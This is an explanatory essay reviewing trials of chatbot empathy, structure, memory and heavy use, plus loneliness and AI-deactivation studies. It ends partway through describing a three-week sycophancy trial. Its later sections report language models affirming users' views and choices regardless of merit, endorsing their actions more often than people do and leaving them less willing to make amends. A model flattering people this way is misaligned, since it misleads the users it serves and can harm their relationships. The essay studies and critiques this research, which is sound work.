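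People with the sociable version reported a stronger bond with Laura, although their overall alliance scores were not significantly higher. They also liked Laura more (5.2 against 4.6 on a seven-point scale) and were keener to continue. But they did not exercise more. Near the end of the month, the two groups averaged almost the same number of days with at least 30 minutes of activity (6.22 and 6.25). The trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more, so a modest benefit is still possible. A company choosing between the two versions by how much people liked Laura would have picked the sociable one with no evidence that it increased exercise.

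### Empathy in an activity coach

In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried to remove only empathy. They built three WhatsApp coaches for inactive people, all using the language model GPT-4o. The non-empathetic coach had instructions not to express empathy, while the standard one expressed it as GPT-4o usually does. The empathetic coach had an extra module that detected remarks such as "I could have done better" and prompted the model to respond as health professionals had responded to similar ones. Every two days, the coach asked how the person was, whether they had exercised and how stressed they felt.

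Each participant used all three coaches, one week at a time, and went through the cycle twice in six weeks. This within-subject design compares people with themselves, so a naturally active person raises the average step count for every version. It needs fewer participants than a trial with separate groups, but people have to stay long enough to try each version. Of the 33 who started, 16 left before trying all three coaches, three filled in the surveys too irregularly, and a set-up error ruled out one more. The analysis covers the remaining 13, who may have been unusually tolerant of all three coaches.

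| Average | Non-empathetic | Standard | Empathetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily steps | 4,741 | 5,217 | 4,885 |
| Change in daily steps within a week | −96 | +82 | +99 |
| Intention to follow the advice (1 to 5) | 4.36 | 4.33 | 4.23 |
| Confidence in being able to follow it (1 to 5) | 4.22 | 4.26 | 4.13 |
| Usefulness of the advice (1 to 5) | 4.06 | 3.96 | 3.87 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and the empathetic coach had the lowest average on all three ratings. Yet in the abstract, Li and colleagues link the more empathetic versions to a larger increase in step counts. This claim appears to rest on the changes within a week, for which they give margins of 824 to 1,346 steps either way. They also estimate that step counts rose by about 69 with each day of the study. That rise alone should have added 300 or 400 steps between the first and last check-in of a week,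 but no version shows a gain of even 100. The weekly changes are evidently too noisy to rank the coaches.

Ratings of the empathetic coach improved relative to those of the non-empathetic coach by 0.011 points per day, both for intention to follow the advice (p = 0.031) and for confidence (p = 0.047). Over six weeks, that is a little under half a point. Intention tended to fall during the study, but it fell more slowly with the empathetic coach. Since that coach's averages were slightly lower overall, its ratings probably started lower and the gap narrowed over time.

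These two results could also be due to chance. Comparing two coaches with the non-empathetic one on four measures takes eight tests. If the coaches were equally good and the tests were independent, at least one p-value would fall below 0.05 about a third of the time. Two such results are less likely, but people who intend to follow advice also tend to feel confident that they can, so the second result adds little evidence to the first.

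The effect of one version can also carry over into the next version's week. For example, if the empathetic coach persuades a student to walk to class and she keeps doing so the following week with the non-empathetic coach, her extra steps will raise the non-empathetic coach's average. Researchers can spread such errors evenly across the versions by using every possible order. Li and colleagues used only three of the six orders, and whenever another coach followed the empathetic one, it was the non-empathetic one. Any lasting benefit of empathy would therefore have made the non-empathetic coach look better.

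Li and colleagues looked at changes within each week partly to avoid this problem, but carry-over can affect these changes too. If a benefit from the empathetic coach wore off gradually, it would appear as a decline during the non-empathetic week. Participants also made their main action plan in the first session, with whichever coach they had first, and later sessions only adjusted it.

The pattern of dropouts looks more favourable to empathy. Of the 18 people who did not complete the six weeks, nine had their last conversation with the non-empathetic coach, six with the standard one and three with the empathetic one. But these numbers are small. If each coach had been equally likely to be someone's last, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

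### What the extra empathy included

Even a much larger version of this trial would not have isolated the effect of empathy. The empathetic coach's module could tell the model to praise the user, offer to review their goals, or agree with their view of other people. One example in its instructions, "Yes, your boss could have been more understanding", takes the user's side as well as showing empathy. If users of this coach had walked further, the cause might have been praise, agreement or a timely question about goals.

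The conversations may also have differed in length. Li and colleagues note that the empathetic coach could prolong them by inviting further discussion, and one participant said its replies had "more words". They suggest generating the advice once and then rewriting it with or without empathy, which would make the content of the two versions more similar.

### Structure and shorter messages

Message length varied even more in a trial of a therapy chatbot. *Structure Matters* (Elahimanesh, Mohammadkhani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a chatbot seems better when software leads it through fixed stages. The 66 participants, all Farsi speakers, each used one of three versions based on GPT-4o for eight days. Two versions taught the Self-Attachment Technique, in which people build an imagined bond between their adult self and their childhood self.

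The staged version divided the conversation into 12 steps, such as asking about feelings, exploring what caused them and suggesting an exercise. Different agents, each with its own instructions, handled different steps. The second version gave a single agent the same instructions and therapy content in one long prompt. The third was a plain chatbot with no therapy content.

| Average | Staged agents | Single agent | Plain chatbot |
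|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived naturalness (1 to 5) | 3.96 | 3.04 | 3.21 |
| Length of the chatbot's messages (characters) | 230 | 409 | 635 |
| Chatbot messages per user | 21 | 15 | 10 |
| Length of the user's messages (characters) | 29 | 39 | 43 |

Users rated the staged version as more natural, and this difference remained significant after correction for the seven ratings in the main comparison. The other six ratings, including trust, empathy and satisfaction, did not differ significantly. With about 22 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.85 standard deviations or more, so the lack of significant differences is weak evidence that the versions were equally good in those respects. The plain chatbot had the highest average rating for empathy.

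The staged chatbot may have seemed natural because of its shorter messages rather than its stages. People usually text each other in short messages, and a chatbot that sends 635 characters at a time can come across as lecturing. The staged version also had more back-and-forth, since users had to send at least two messages about their feelings before it could move on. Researchers could test the effect of message length by telling the single agent to keep its messages to about 230 characters. If users then found it just as natural, the stages would not be needed to make the chatbot seem natural.

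The staged version also kept a long-term summary of what users had told it, and used that summary and their current mood to choose exercises. The single agent kept no such summary and chose exercises from a fixed schedule. The trial therefore cannot separate the effect of structure from the effects of memory, message length and exercise selection. Elahimanesh and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the agents from the memory, but they still conclude that keeping the content constant isolated the effect of structure.

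The trial also does not show that the staged version was better therapy, since a chatbot can sound more like a person without being more helpful. Elahimanesh and colleagues did not test whether anyone's symptoms improved, and even users of the staged version received fewer than three messages a day from it on average.

### Memory and the instructions that came with it

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tested memory in a much larger trial at Google DeepMind. Participants talked to a chatbot about their relationships with other people for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The control group's chatbot kept nothing from one day to the next. A second group's chatbot received a summary of their earlier conversations, and a third group's received a summary of their answers to a long questionnaire about their life, personality and values. Of the 1,107 people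 who completed the first day, 992 were in the final analysis, and dropout did not differ significantly between the groups.

Neither kind of personalisation made people feel significantly closer to the chatbot. On a seven-point scale, closeness averaged 4.16 in the control group, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with the questionnaire. Personalisation also did not significantly change how deep people found the conversations or how much they regretted sharing information. In a final task, participants listed uses for a paperclip and could ask an AI assistant for ideas, some of which were physically impossible. The personalised groups accepted about as many impossible ideas as the control group.

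Closeness increased by about 0.15 points per session in the control group and at a similar rate in the other two groups. Participants also came to see the chatbot as more competent and useful. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that repeated exposure explains these changes better than personalisation does.

The evidence about exposure is weaker, because everyone had five sessions. The topic also changed each day, and planning a difficult conversation may feel more personal than describing an ideal relationship. A trial could separate the effects of exposure and topic by randomising the order of the topics, or by giving some people fewer sessions. The randomised comparison between the groups is more reliable, and it suggests that five days of memory could have added at most about a third of a point to closeness beyond the increase in the control group. A chatbot that remembers months of someone's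 life might have a larger effect. Akbulut and colleagues also cite a trial of relationship-seeking behaviour in which memory had no detectable effect on social and emotional health.

On the first day, people in the memory group were less willing than the control group to act on the chatbot's advice, by 0.34 points on a seven-point scale. The chatbot had no earlier conversations to remember that day, so this gap is the clearest sign of an unintended difference between the versions. The questionnaire group showed a similar gap of 0.39 points. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may dislike advice from a chatbot that already seems to know them, but this can't explain the gap in the memory group.

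They also give a more convincing explanation: the chatbots had different instructions. The personalised versions were told to avoid generic replies, use what they knew about the user without saying so, match the user's tone and emotional intensity, and avoid alarming language. The published instructions for the control version do not include these requirements. A chatbot told to personalise its replies but given no information about the user may have offered vaguer advice, or its calmer tone may have made the advice seem less urgent.

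This matters for the later days too, because the instructions still differed. If the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations made people more willing to take advice but the extra instructions made them less willing, the two effects could partly cancel out. The control group could instead have had the same instructions with an empty summary. The first day would then have served as a check, because the two groups should have given similar ratings until there was something to remember.

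### Differences that users notice and differences that they miss

Users of the personalised chatbots rated the replies as more personal than the control group did, by d = 0.67 with memory and d = 0.79 with the questionnaire. So the lack of an effect on closeness is unlikely to be because users didn't notice the personalisation.

Many users of the activity coaches, by contrast, did not notice a real difference in empathy. To check whether the coaches behaved as intended, Li and colleagues had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rate 237 conversations for empathy. It scored the non-empathetic coach significantly lower than the other two on all three aspects of empathy, while the standard and empathetic coaches did not differ significantly. But participants' own empathy ratings did not differ significantly between the coaches, and some people rated the non-empathetic coach as the most empathetic.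 In interviews, some explained that they had not expected empathy from an exercise coach or did not care about it.

A manipulation check based only on users' impressions would therefore have suggested that the coach's behaviour had not changed, while one based only on the text would have suggested that it had, without showing whether users noticed. A trial needs both checks, because a null result means something different if users never noticed the behaviour.

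Li and colleagues argue that empathy can work without being noticed, for example if a warm tone makes advice more persuasive to someone who does not notice it. They cite as evidence that participants gave higher ratings after conversations that Gemini rated as warmer. The strongest correlation was with the usefulness of the advice (0.25). But the participants partly determined how warm a conversation was. Someone who reports a long walk gives the coach a reason to be enthusiastic, and may also find its advice useful because the week is going well. When the researchers varied empathy themselves, the empathetic coach received the lowest average rating for usefulness, although the difference was not significant.

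Users can also be unaware of changes in their behaviour. In the personalisation trial, the memory group did not describe their conversations as more intimate than the control group did. But Akbulut and colleagues counted the pieces of personal information in the messages and found that the number rose faster from day to day in the memory group. This analysis was exploratory, and the difference in the overall average (3.34 against 3.04) was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. If the effect is real, a chatbot's memory can lead people to reveal more about themselves without realising it, and a questionnaire would not detect the change.

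## Heavy use and loneliness in trials and in records of ordinary use

Participants in the memory trial talked to their chatbot for a fixed 15 to 20 minutes a day. Ordinary users decide how long to talk, and some talk for hours. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial completed by 981 people. They had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, but could continue for as long as they liked.

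The researchers, from MIT and OpenAI, randomly assigned each person one of three modes and one of three types of conversation. Some people typed, some could speak to a voice told to be engaging, and some could speak to a voice told to be professional and emotionally distant. Within each mode, a third of the people got a personal topic each day, such as reflecting on their most treasured memory. Another third got a practical topic, such as learning to budget, and the rest chose their own.

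Neither the mode nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use of it. But people who chose to use the chatbot more ended the study worse off, whichever version they had.

About 327 people used each mode, so a simple comparison between two modes could reliably detect differences of about 0.22 standard deviations or more. Large effects are therefore unlikely, but small ones remain possible.

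The names of the modes are also a poor guide to how the chatbot behaved. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to search the trial's conversations for emotional cues, such as pet names or personal questions. The engaging voice gave more of these cues than the neutral voice, but the text version gave more than either. People with a voice version could also type. The comparison of voice with text was therefore not a comparison of a warmer chatbot with a cooler one.

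### How heavy users can be lonelier when the chatbot has no effect

The link between heavy use and worse outcomes is only a correlation, although it comes from a randomised trial. The researchers randomly assigned the mode and topic, but participants chose how long to spend with the chatbot. People who talk to a chatbot for an hour a day may differ in many ways from people who stop after five minutes.

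Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot that has no effect on loneliness. Of these, 200 are lonely and average 6 on a loneliness scale, while the other 800 average 3. Lonely people have more empty evenings, so 60 per cent of them become heavy users, compared with 20 per cent of the others.

| | Heavy users | Light users | Average loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely people | 120 | 80 | 6 |
| Others | 160 | 640 | 3 |

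Heavy users then average (120 × 6 + 160 × 3)/280 = 4.29, and light users average (80 × 6 + 640 × 3)/720 = 3.33. The heavy users are lonelier by almost a point, only because a larger share of them were lonely to begin with. Heavy users can be lonelier on average even when heavy use helps them. If it made each heavy user half a point less lonely, their average would be 3.79, which is still higher than the light users' 3.33.

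Researchers who measure loneliness at the start can compare lonely people with other lonely people, and in this example the gap would disappear. But real questionnaires measure loneliness imperfectly, and some reasons for heavy use arise later. If a woman's partner moves out in the second week, she may talk to the chatbot every evening and be lonelier at the end of the month, and researchers could not tell why from her first-day score.

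The trial's reported results have changed since the first version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, came out in March 2025. In Phang and colleagues' summary of the findings at that stage, people who used either voice were less lonely, less dependent on the chatbot and less prone to problematic use than those who used text, after adjustment for how long they had used the chatbot. People assigned personal topics were lonelier than those who chose their own. The abstract of the revised version reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions, so the trial is no longer good evidence that voice protects people or that personal topics harm them.

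Adjusting for time spent is risky because the mode can change how long people talk. In the heaviest-using tenth of participants, the most common combination was the engaging voice with no set topic. In a made-up example, neither voice nor text affects loneliness, but voice leads more people to talk for a long time. Of 100 people with each mode, 20 are lonely, with an average loneliness score of 6, and 80 are not, with an average of 3. With text, 12 of the lonely people and 8 of the others become heavy users, and these 20 average 4.8. With voice, 12 of the lonely people and 48 of the others become heavy users, and these 60 average 3.6. Voice would seem to reduce loneliness among heavy users, but the difference arises only because more people who were not lonely became heavy users with voice. Comparing everyone with voice to everyone with text avoids this mistake, since both groups average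 3.6.

The trial also had no group without AI. After four weeks, participants were on average less lonely and socialised less with other people, but ChatGPT could have caused both changes, one of them or neither. Dropout makes these averages even harder to interpret, because only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed the study. The trial first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of the first week, so it could not detect any change in the first few days.

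### Who chooses to talk, and who stays

A company's own records cover far more people than a trial can. Phang and colleagues also ran their automated search on more than three million ordinary ChatGPT conversations, without any human reading them. They followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for up to three months. For most, any given emotional cue appeared rarely or never, but for a small number, some cues appeared in more than half of their conversations. People who considered ChatGPT a friend had more emotional conversations than those who did not.

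These records show who uses ChatGPT emotionally, but they are poor evidence of how any version of it affects people. In an earlier sample of ordinary conversations, most of the cues were three to ten times as common in voice as in text. In the trial, where the researchers assigned the mode, the chatbot gave more emotional cues in text than in voice. The two comparisons differ in other ways, including the tasks people had, but self-selection probably explains much of the contrast, because someone who wants company may choose to speak, while someone who wants help with a spreadsheet will usually type.

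Regression to the mean also complicates records that follow people over time. People who stand out on one occasion tend to be closer to their own average on the next. Phang and colleagues chose as their heavy users people who were among the 1,000 most active users of the voice mode on a particular day. A man might have made the list because he talked to ChatGPT all night after a row with his wife. His later conversations would probably be calmer even if ChatGPT did nothing to calm him. Emotional cues did mostly stay level or decline, though they increased for a minority. Phang and colleagues say they could not tell whether the chatbot or events in people's lives caused the increases.

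This matters more when researchers want to know whether a chatbot treats an illness. Hull and colleagues' study of Ash, the chatbot trained for mental health, admitted only people who scored at least 10 on a depression or anxiety questionnaire. People also tend to look for a mental health app when they feel unusually bad. Suppose that people who download one have an average PHQ-9 score of 12, and that scores from one month to the next correlate at 0.7. Someone who scores 16 can then expect to score 12 + 0.7 × (16 − 12) = 14.8 a month later without any treatment.

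Hull and colleagues argue that Ash's users improved more than the control groups in psychotherapy trials, whose symptoms fell by 16 per cent on average. This is a reasonable point in Ash's favour, but those control groups were different people, recruited in different ways, and Hull and colleagues included only users who completed at least one follow-up questionnaire.

To see how much such a rule can matter, imagine that 100 people try an app. Fifty improve by 4 points and fifty get worse by 2, so the average improvement is 1 point. If 40 of those who improved but only 20 of those who got worse return for the follow-up, the average among those who return is (40 × 4 − 20 × 2)/60 = 2 points, which makes the app look twice as effective as it was.

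Only 35 per cent of Ash's users had any session in the second half of the year, but the drop in depression was as large at 12 months as at ten weeks. The benefit may have lasted after people stopped using the chatbot, or many of them may have recovered for other reasons, such as starting an antidepressant or finding a therapist in the same month. Without a comparison group, these recoveries are counted as benefits of the chatbot.

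A larger study of Ash has the same weakness. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,284 new users who answered questions at the start and after four weeks. Satisfaction with life and relationships, sleep, and the number of days people left home all improved slightly, by 0.14 to 0.26 standard deviations. But these users joined between January and June, so lighter evenings may be one reason that those in the northern hemisphere left home more often. The researchers also checked whether the chatbot was flattering people into an inflated view of themselves, and found that users did not become more likely to believe they had special abilities.

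People who used Ash on more days reported higher life satisfaction and felt more strongly that they and Ash were working towards agreed goals. Each extra day of use went with a life-satisfaction score 0.027 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10, after adjustment for the starting score, so ten extra days went with a difference of about a quarter of a point. The number of messages people sent did not predict any of the four measures of how they were doing.

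Heavy users of Ash did better than light users, while heavy users in the ChatGPT trial did worse. Ash may help people and ChatGPT may harm them, but these results could also occur if neither chatbot had any effect. People who feel slightly better may credit a mental health app and keep using it, while those who feel no better stop. Improvement would then cause use, which is known as reverse causation. Similarly, people with nobody else to talk to may talk to ChatGPT for longer.

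The chatbot can also change during a study. Hull and colleagues' data span 16 months, from May 2025 to September 2026, and a company may update its model several times in such a period. If results improved after an update, the reason might be the update, the season or a new advertisement that attracted people with milder problems.

### When users shape the replies they get

The same chatbot can behave differently with different people. Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, studied 187,093 conversations donated by 766 people, who also filled in the PHQ-8, a questionnaire about symptoms of depression in the previous two weeks. The 195 people with at least moderate symptoms had a larger share of conversations about mental health (5.7 per cent, against 3.1 per cent for the other participants) and used ChatGPT more between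 11 at night and 5 in the morning. They were also more than twice as likely to ask for support in the conversations that the researchers checked for such requests.

ChatGPT agreed uncritically with the more depressed group somewhat more often (d = 0.29), according to the language model that rated its replies. The difference did not hold up once Sehgal and colleagues adjusted for the topic, the model, the date and participants' characteristics, so it is weak evidence that uncritical agreement makes people depressed. ChatGPT was apparently responding more to what depressed participants wrote about than to their depression. For example, a user who asks whether she was right to be hurt invites more agreement than one who asks for a train timetable.

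Adjusting for topic could also remove a real effect. If a sympathetic reply about a quarrel encourages someone to return with more personal problems, the change in topics is part of the reply's effect. The order of events is also unclear, because the questionnaire covered only the last two weeks, while many of the histories went back months. Sehgal and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion about whether ChatGPT affected anyone's symptoms.

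### A year of loneliness and chatbot use

Repeated surveys can at least show which change came first. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, participants could answer up to four times, four months apart, and said how often they had used chatbots for social purposes such as companionship or advice on life decisions. In each survey, between 26 and 30 per cent had used them this way.

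Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and that people whose use had increased tended to feel more isolated four months after that. They measured isolation with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected also tended to use chatbots more later, but greater use did not predict a significant loss of connection.

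Dunn's explanation for the difference, given in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that a general sense of being connected to others is fairly stable, so chatbot use is more likely to affect the feeling of isolation, which changes more easily. This is plausible, but measurement error might produce the same pattern. Answers to a single question vary from day to day. A lonely man who answers on a good day will look no more isolated than his neighbours, but he may still talk to a chatbot more than they do. Four months later, he will probably give a more typical, lonelier answer. His chatbot use would then have predicted a rise in isolation that it did not cause. A broader set of questions is less vulnerable to this problem.

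Folk and Dunn also asked about events that might both make people lonely and lead them to use a chatbot, including moving house and breaking up with a partner. Break-ups tended to come before a loss of social connection but not before an increase in chatbot use, so they are unlikely to explain the results. Slower changes, such as worsening depression or friends drifting apart, are harder to rule out. Only 979 of the 2,149 participants answered all four surveys. The Association for Psychological Science's article states that greater chatbot use "led to" greater isolation, which is more than the study can show. The researchers urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

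### Two weeks without AI

An experiment can avoid many of these problems by taking AI away from people who already use it. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. They randomly assigned 306 people to go without AI assistants for 14 days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services and checked whether people were messaging ChatGPT from any device.

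Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group (p = 0.03). The 14-day group also had 0.18 standard deviations more in-person contact and felt better supported by others. They did not spend significantly less time working. Neither their emotional state nor their general wellbeing changed significantly compared with the one-day group.

The difference in loneliness was very small, but two weeks after the experiment, when everyone could use AI again, the 14-day group was still less lonely by 0.16. Its members also reported using AI less than the other group, although there was no significant difference in the ChatGPT logs that about half of the participants shared.

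The participants knew which group they were in, and some may have expected to become more sociable without AI or made a special effort to. The final survey was completed by 86 per cent of the 14-day group but only 74 per cent of the one-day group, perhaps because the 14-day group could earn a bonus of $80 and the one-day group less than $6. Zhao and colleagues got similar results after giving more weight to people who resembled those who had dropped out, but this can correct only for differences they had measured. Of those in the 14-day group who stayed to the end, 19 per cent broke the rules at some point, which probably made the effect look smaller.

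The experiment is good evidence that access to AI assistants made these users slightly lonelier, but it does not identify which feature was responsible, because the extension removed sympathy, advice and memory along with recipes and help with spreadsheets. About 84 per cent of the participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and a fifth had never used AI for social purposes, so simulated friendship is unlikely to be the main reason. In response to an open question, some people in the 14-day group said they had asked relatives or colleagues for help that they would normally have sought from AI. If users are lonelier because they ask each other for help less often, making the chatbot less warm would not help them, but having it suggest asking a friend might.

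Zhao and colleagues also found signs that social contact explained part of the effect. People in the 14-day group spent more time socialising after a week and enjoyed it more, and both were associated with less loneliness at the end. But this mediation analysis was exploratory, and the researchers did not randomise socialising.

Giving up AI had almost the same effect however much time people normally spent with it each day. If every hour with a chatbot made people lonelier, the heaviest users should have benefited most from stopping. However, people estimated their own daily use, and everyone in the study used ChatGPT regularly, so a comparison with very light users might have given a different result. The effect was larger for people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because AI had become a bigger part of their routines, but early adopters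 may also differ from later users in other ways.

### Experiments that companies could run on live systems

A company that runs a chatbot can test one behaviour by changing it for a random half of its users, for example by stopping the chatbot from ending its replies with a question. To detect an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, the company would need about 15.7/0.05² = 6,280 people in each group. That is a large sample for a university study but a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users, who already numbered more than 400 million a week in early 2025.

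A company's existing usage records would not be enough to show how each version affects people. If people spent longer talking to one version, they might be enjoying it, depending on it or struggling to get a useful answer. The company would have to ask people how they were, and unhappy users of one version might be more likely to answer than unhappy users of the other. Phang and colleagues also hold that users should be told about experiments on their emotional wellbeing and should choose whether to take part. That seems right, but the results would then apply only to the sort of people who volunteer.

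Such a trial also assumes that one person's version does not affect anyone else, which is doubtful for loneliness. If a chatbot leads a woman to see less of her sister, the sister may become lonelier too, even if she uses the other version or no chatbot at all. Assigning the same version to everyone in a town would reduce the problem, but the company would then need many towns.

Randomisation could also help show whether heavy use itself does harm. A company could show a random half of its users a reminder to take a break after 30 minutes. If the reminder cut average use by five minutes a day and lowered loneliness by 0.02 standard deviations, the implied effect of ten extra minutes a day would be to raise loneliness by about 0.04 standard deviations. This calculation assumes that the reminder affects loneliness only by reducing use. A reminder that suggested phoning a friend would violate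 that assumption, because the call might help even if the person went straight back to the chatbot. Detecting an effect of 0.02 would take about 39,250 people in each group.

Companies often release a feature to some users before others, and researchers can use the delay to estimate the feature's effect. Suppose a chatbot gains memory in one group of countries in March and in another group in June. Between February and May, average loneliness falls from 3.5 to 3.2 in the first group and from 3.6 to 3.5 in the second. Loneliness fell by 0.3 points in the first group and 0.1 in the second, so memory's estimated effect is a reduction of 0.2 points. This method, called difference-in-differences, allows the groups to start at different levels but assumes that without the new feature they would have changed by the same amount. Warmer weather or a holiday in one group of countries could make that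 assumption false. If the company chose at random who got memory first, and released no other changes at the same time, any difference not caused by memory would be due to chance.

An accidental fault can sometimes serve as an experiment. If a fault erased the chatbot's memory for some accounts and not others, comparing the two groups would show how memory had affected people, as long as the fault struck accounts regardless of how their owners felt or used the chatbot. A fault that was more likely to hit accounts with very long histories would not meet this condition, because it would hit the heaviest users most often. An outage of the whole service would be less informative about individual ingredients because, like the two weeks without AI, it removes everything at once, and if it lasts only a few hours it may just annoy people.

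Outside researchers can make similar comparisons with public data. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) compares Reddit users who had mentioned using an AI companion with users who had not, over the year before and the year after the first mention. The researchers matched people by how likely they seemed to take up a companion, then used difference-in-differences to compare how the two groups changed. But users chose for themselves whether to take up a companion, and people may look for one just as their lives are getting worse. If a man starts talking to an AI companion a week after his wife leaves him, someone whose earlier posts resembled his is a poor guide to how he would have fared without it.

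## Trials of chatbots that affirm, stay neutral or challenge

Researchers have also tried to vary a single behaviour in experiments on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to affirm people's views and choices regardless of merit.

Researchers can isolate affirmation by giving every participant the same language model, with the same instructions on tone and format, and changing only how it responds to the user's views. Suppose the woman whose colleague took credit for her work says she wants to quit. An affirming version might tell her that leaving is the right decision. A neutral version might list things to consider before resigning, and a challenging one might ask whether the colleague knew the work was hers. If the replies are equally warm and long, a difference between randomly assigned groups should come from how the chatbot responded to users' views.

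The neutral version is the hardest to build, because language models tend to agree with people even when not told to. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including the now outdated GPT-4o, and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did.

### One conversation about a quarrel

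Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 American adults. In two of them, people imagined being in one of four disputes adapted from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. In each case the forum had judged the person to be in the wrong. Participants then read an AI reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third experiment, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with an affirming or a disapproving chatbot.

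The table gives the estimated effect of affirmation compared with disapproval, in points on scales from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute, style also varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, stated source also varied (801 people) | Real dispute, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
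| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

All these differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Judging by the width of the confidence intervals, affirmation in the live chat raised people's belief that they were right by about 0.6 standard deviations and lowered their willingness to make amends by about 0.25. In letters to the other person in the dispute, half of those who had received affirmation apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the others.

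The effects were smaller for real disputes, perhaps because people had already made up their minds. They might be smaller still for serious disputes. In the first version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say they asked about ambiguous conflicts, which leave room for people to change their minds, and fairly minor ones, to avoid causing distress.

The two experiments with imagined disputes were 2 by 2 factorial trials, which helps to separate the effect of affirmation from that of other factors. One varied both affirmation and whether the reply was warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. The style of the reply did not significantly change how right people felt, how willing they were to make amends, or the effect of affirmation on either. A trial of this size could have missed an interaction smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations, but warmth is clearly not needed for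 affirmation to have these effects.

The other experiment varied whether participants were told that the reply came from a person or an AI. People trusted the reply less and thought it was worse when they believed an AI had written it, but affirmation changed their judgement of the dispute about as much as when they believed a person had. Labelling a chatbot as an AI may therefore do little to protect people from flattery.

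None of the experiments had a neutral group, which is a serious gap. In the live chat, people rated their own rightness at about 5.2 after talking to the affirming chatbot and about 4.2 after talking to the disapproving one. Without a neutral group, it is unclear how much of that difference came from affirmation making people surer they were right and how much from criticism making them doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues say they left out neutral replies because people often took them as implied approval.

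Affirming replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. The harm might come from that omission. If so, a chatbot could take the user's side and still encourage an apology by describing how the quarrel looked to the other person.

### Affirmation compared with a neutral reply

In early 2026, another team filled part of this gap with five studies of 3,075 American adults. All the chatbots used the same version of GPT-4o. The affirming one had instructions to be sycophantic. The neutral one wrote each reply without instructions about agreeing or disagreeing, and a second request to a language model then removed any validating language. Some studies also had a challenging version, which received the neutral version's instructions plus a hidden exchange in which a user asked it to point out flaws and contradictions in their reasoning.

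The researchers used benchmarks, ratings by a language model and participants' own impressions to confirm that the versions differed in how much they validated and challenged people. But the affirming replies did not go through the second step, and rewriting a reply to remove validation may also make it shorter or stiffer. The affirming chatbot's advice was also more self-focused and less considerate of others. These trials therefore measure the combined effect of affirmation and whatever tends to come with it.

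In the first study, 228 people said how important various kinds of support would be to them, either from an AI or from someone close, but they did not talk to a chatbot. They wanted emotional support (d = 0.77) and recognition of their strengths (d = 0.64) much more from someone close than from an AI, but valued information from both about equally.

In the second, 391 people discussed a personal problem with either the affirming or the neutral chatbot. Those who used the affirming one felt they got more emotional support (d = 0.54), more recognition (d = 0.73) and more certainty about what to do (d = 0.39) than those who used the neutral one. They did not find it significantly more informative (d = 0.07). Affirmation thus mainly provided the kinds of support people usually want from friends and family.

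In the third study, 592 people talked about a problem with one of the chatbots, then imagined discussing it with a particular friend, relative or partner. Those who had received affirmation expected that it would take slightly more effort to make this person understand them (d = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.27). The study did not follow up to see whether people had the conversation or how it went.

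An additional experiment, with 1,099 people, addresses the gap in the work of Cheng and colleagues by comparing an affirming chatbot with a neutral one. After one conversation about a conflict, users of the affirming chatbot blamed the other person no more than users of the neutral one did, and they were no worse at seeing the other side. Disapproval may therefore have caused much of the difference that Cheng and colleagues found. However, the two studies did not measure identical outcomes, and a woman can blame her sister no more than before and still feel less inclined to ring her. If people take neutral replies as mild approval, the comparison would also understate the effect of affirmation.

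### Three weeks of advice

The fourth study was the largest and longest. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people, chosen to resemble the American population in age, gender and ethnicity, to the affirming chatbot, the neutral one, the challenging one or no AI. Those assigned a chatbot had 12 conversations of at least seven turns each over three weeks. They chose from 16 topics about things they had done or were considering that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Affirmation is more likely to do harm on these topics than in a conversation about what to cook. The chatbots had no memory of earlier conversations.

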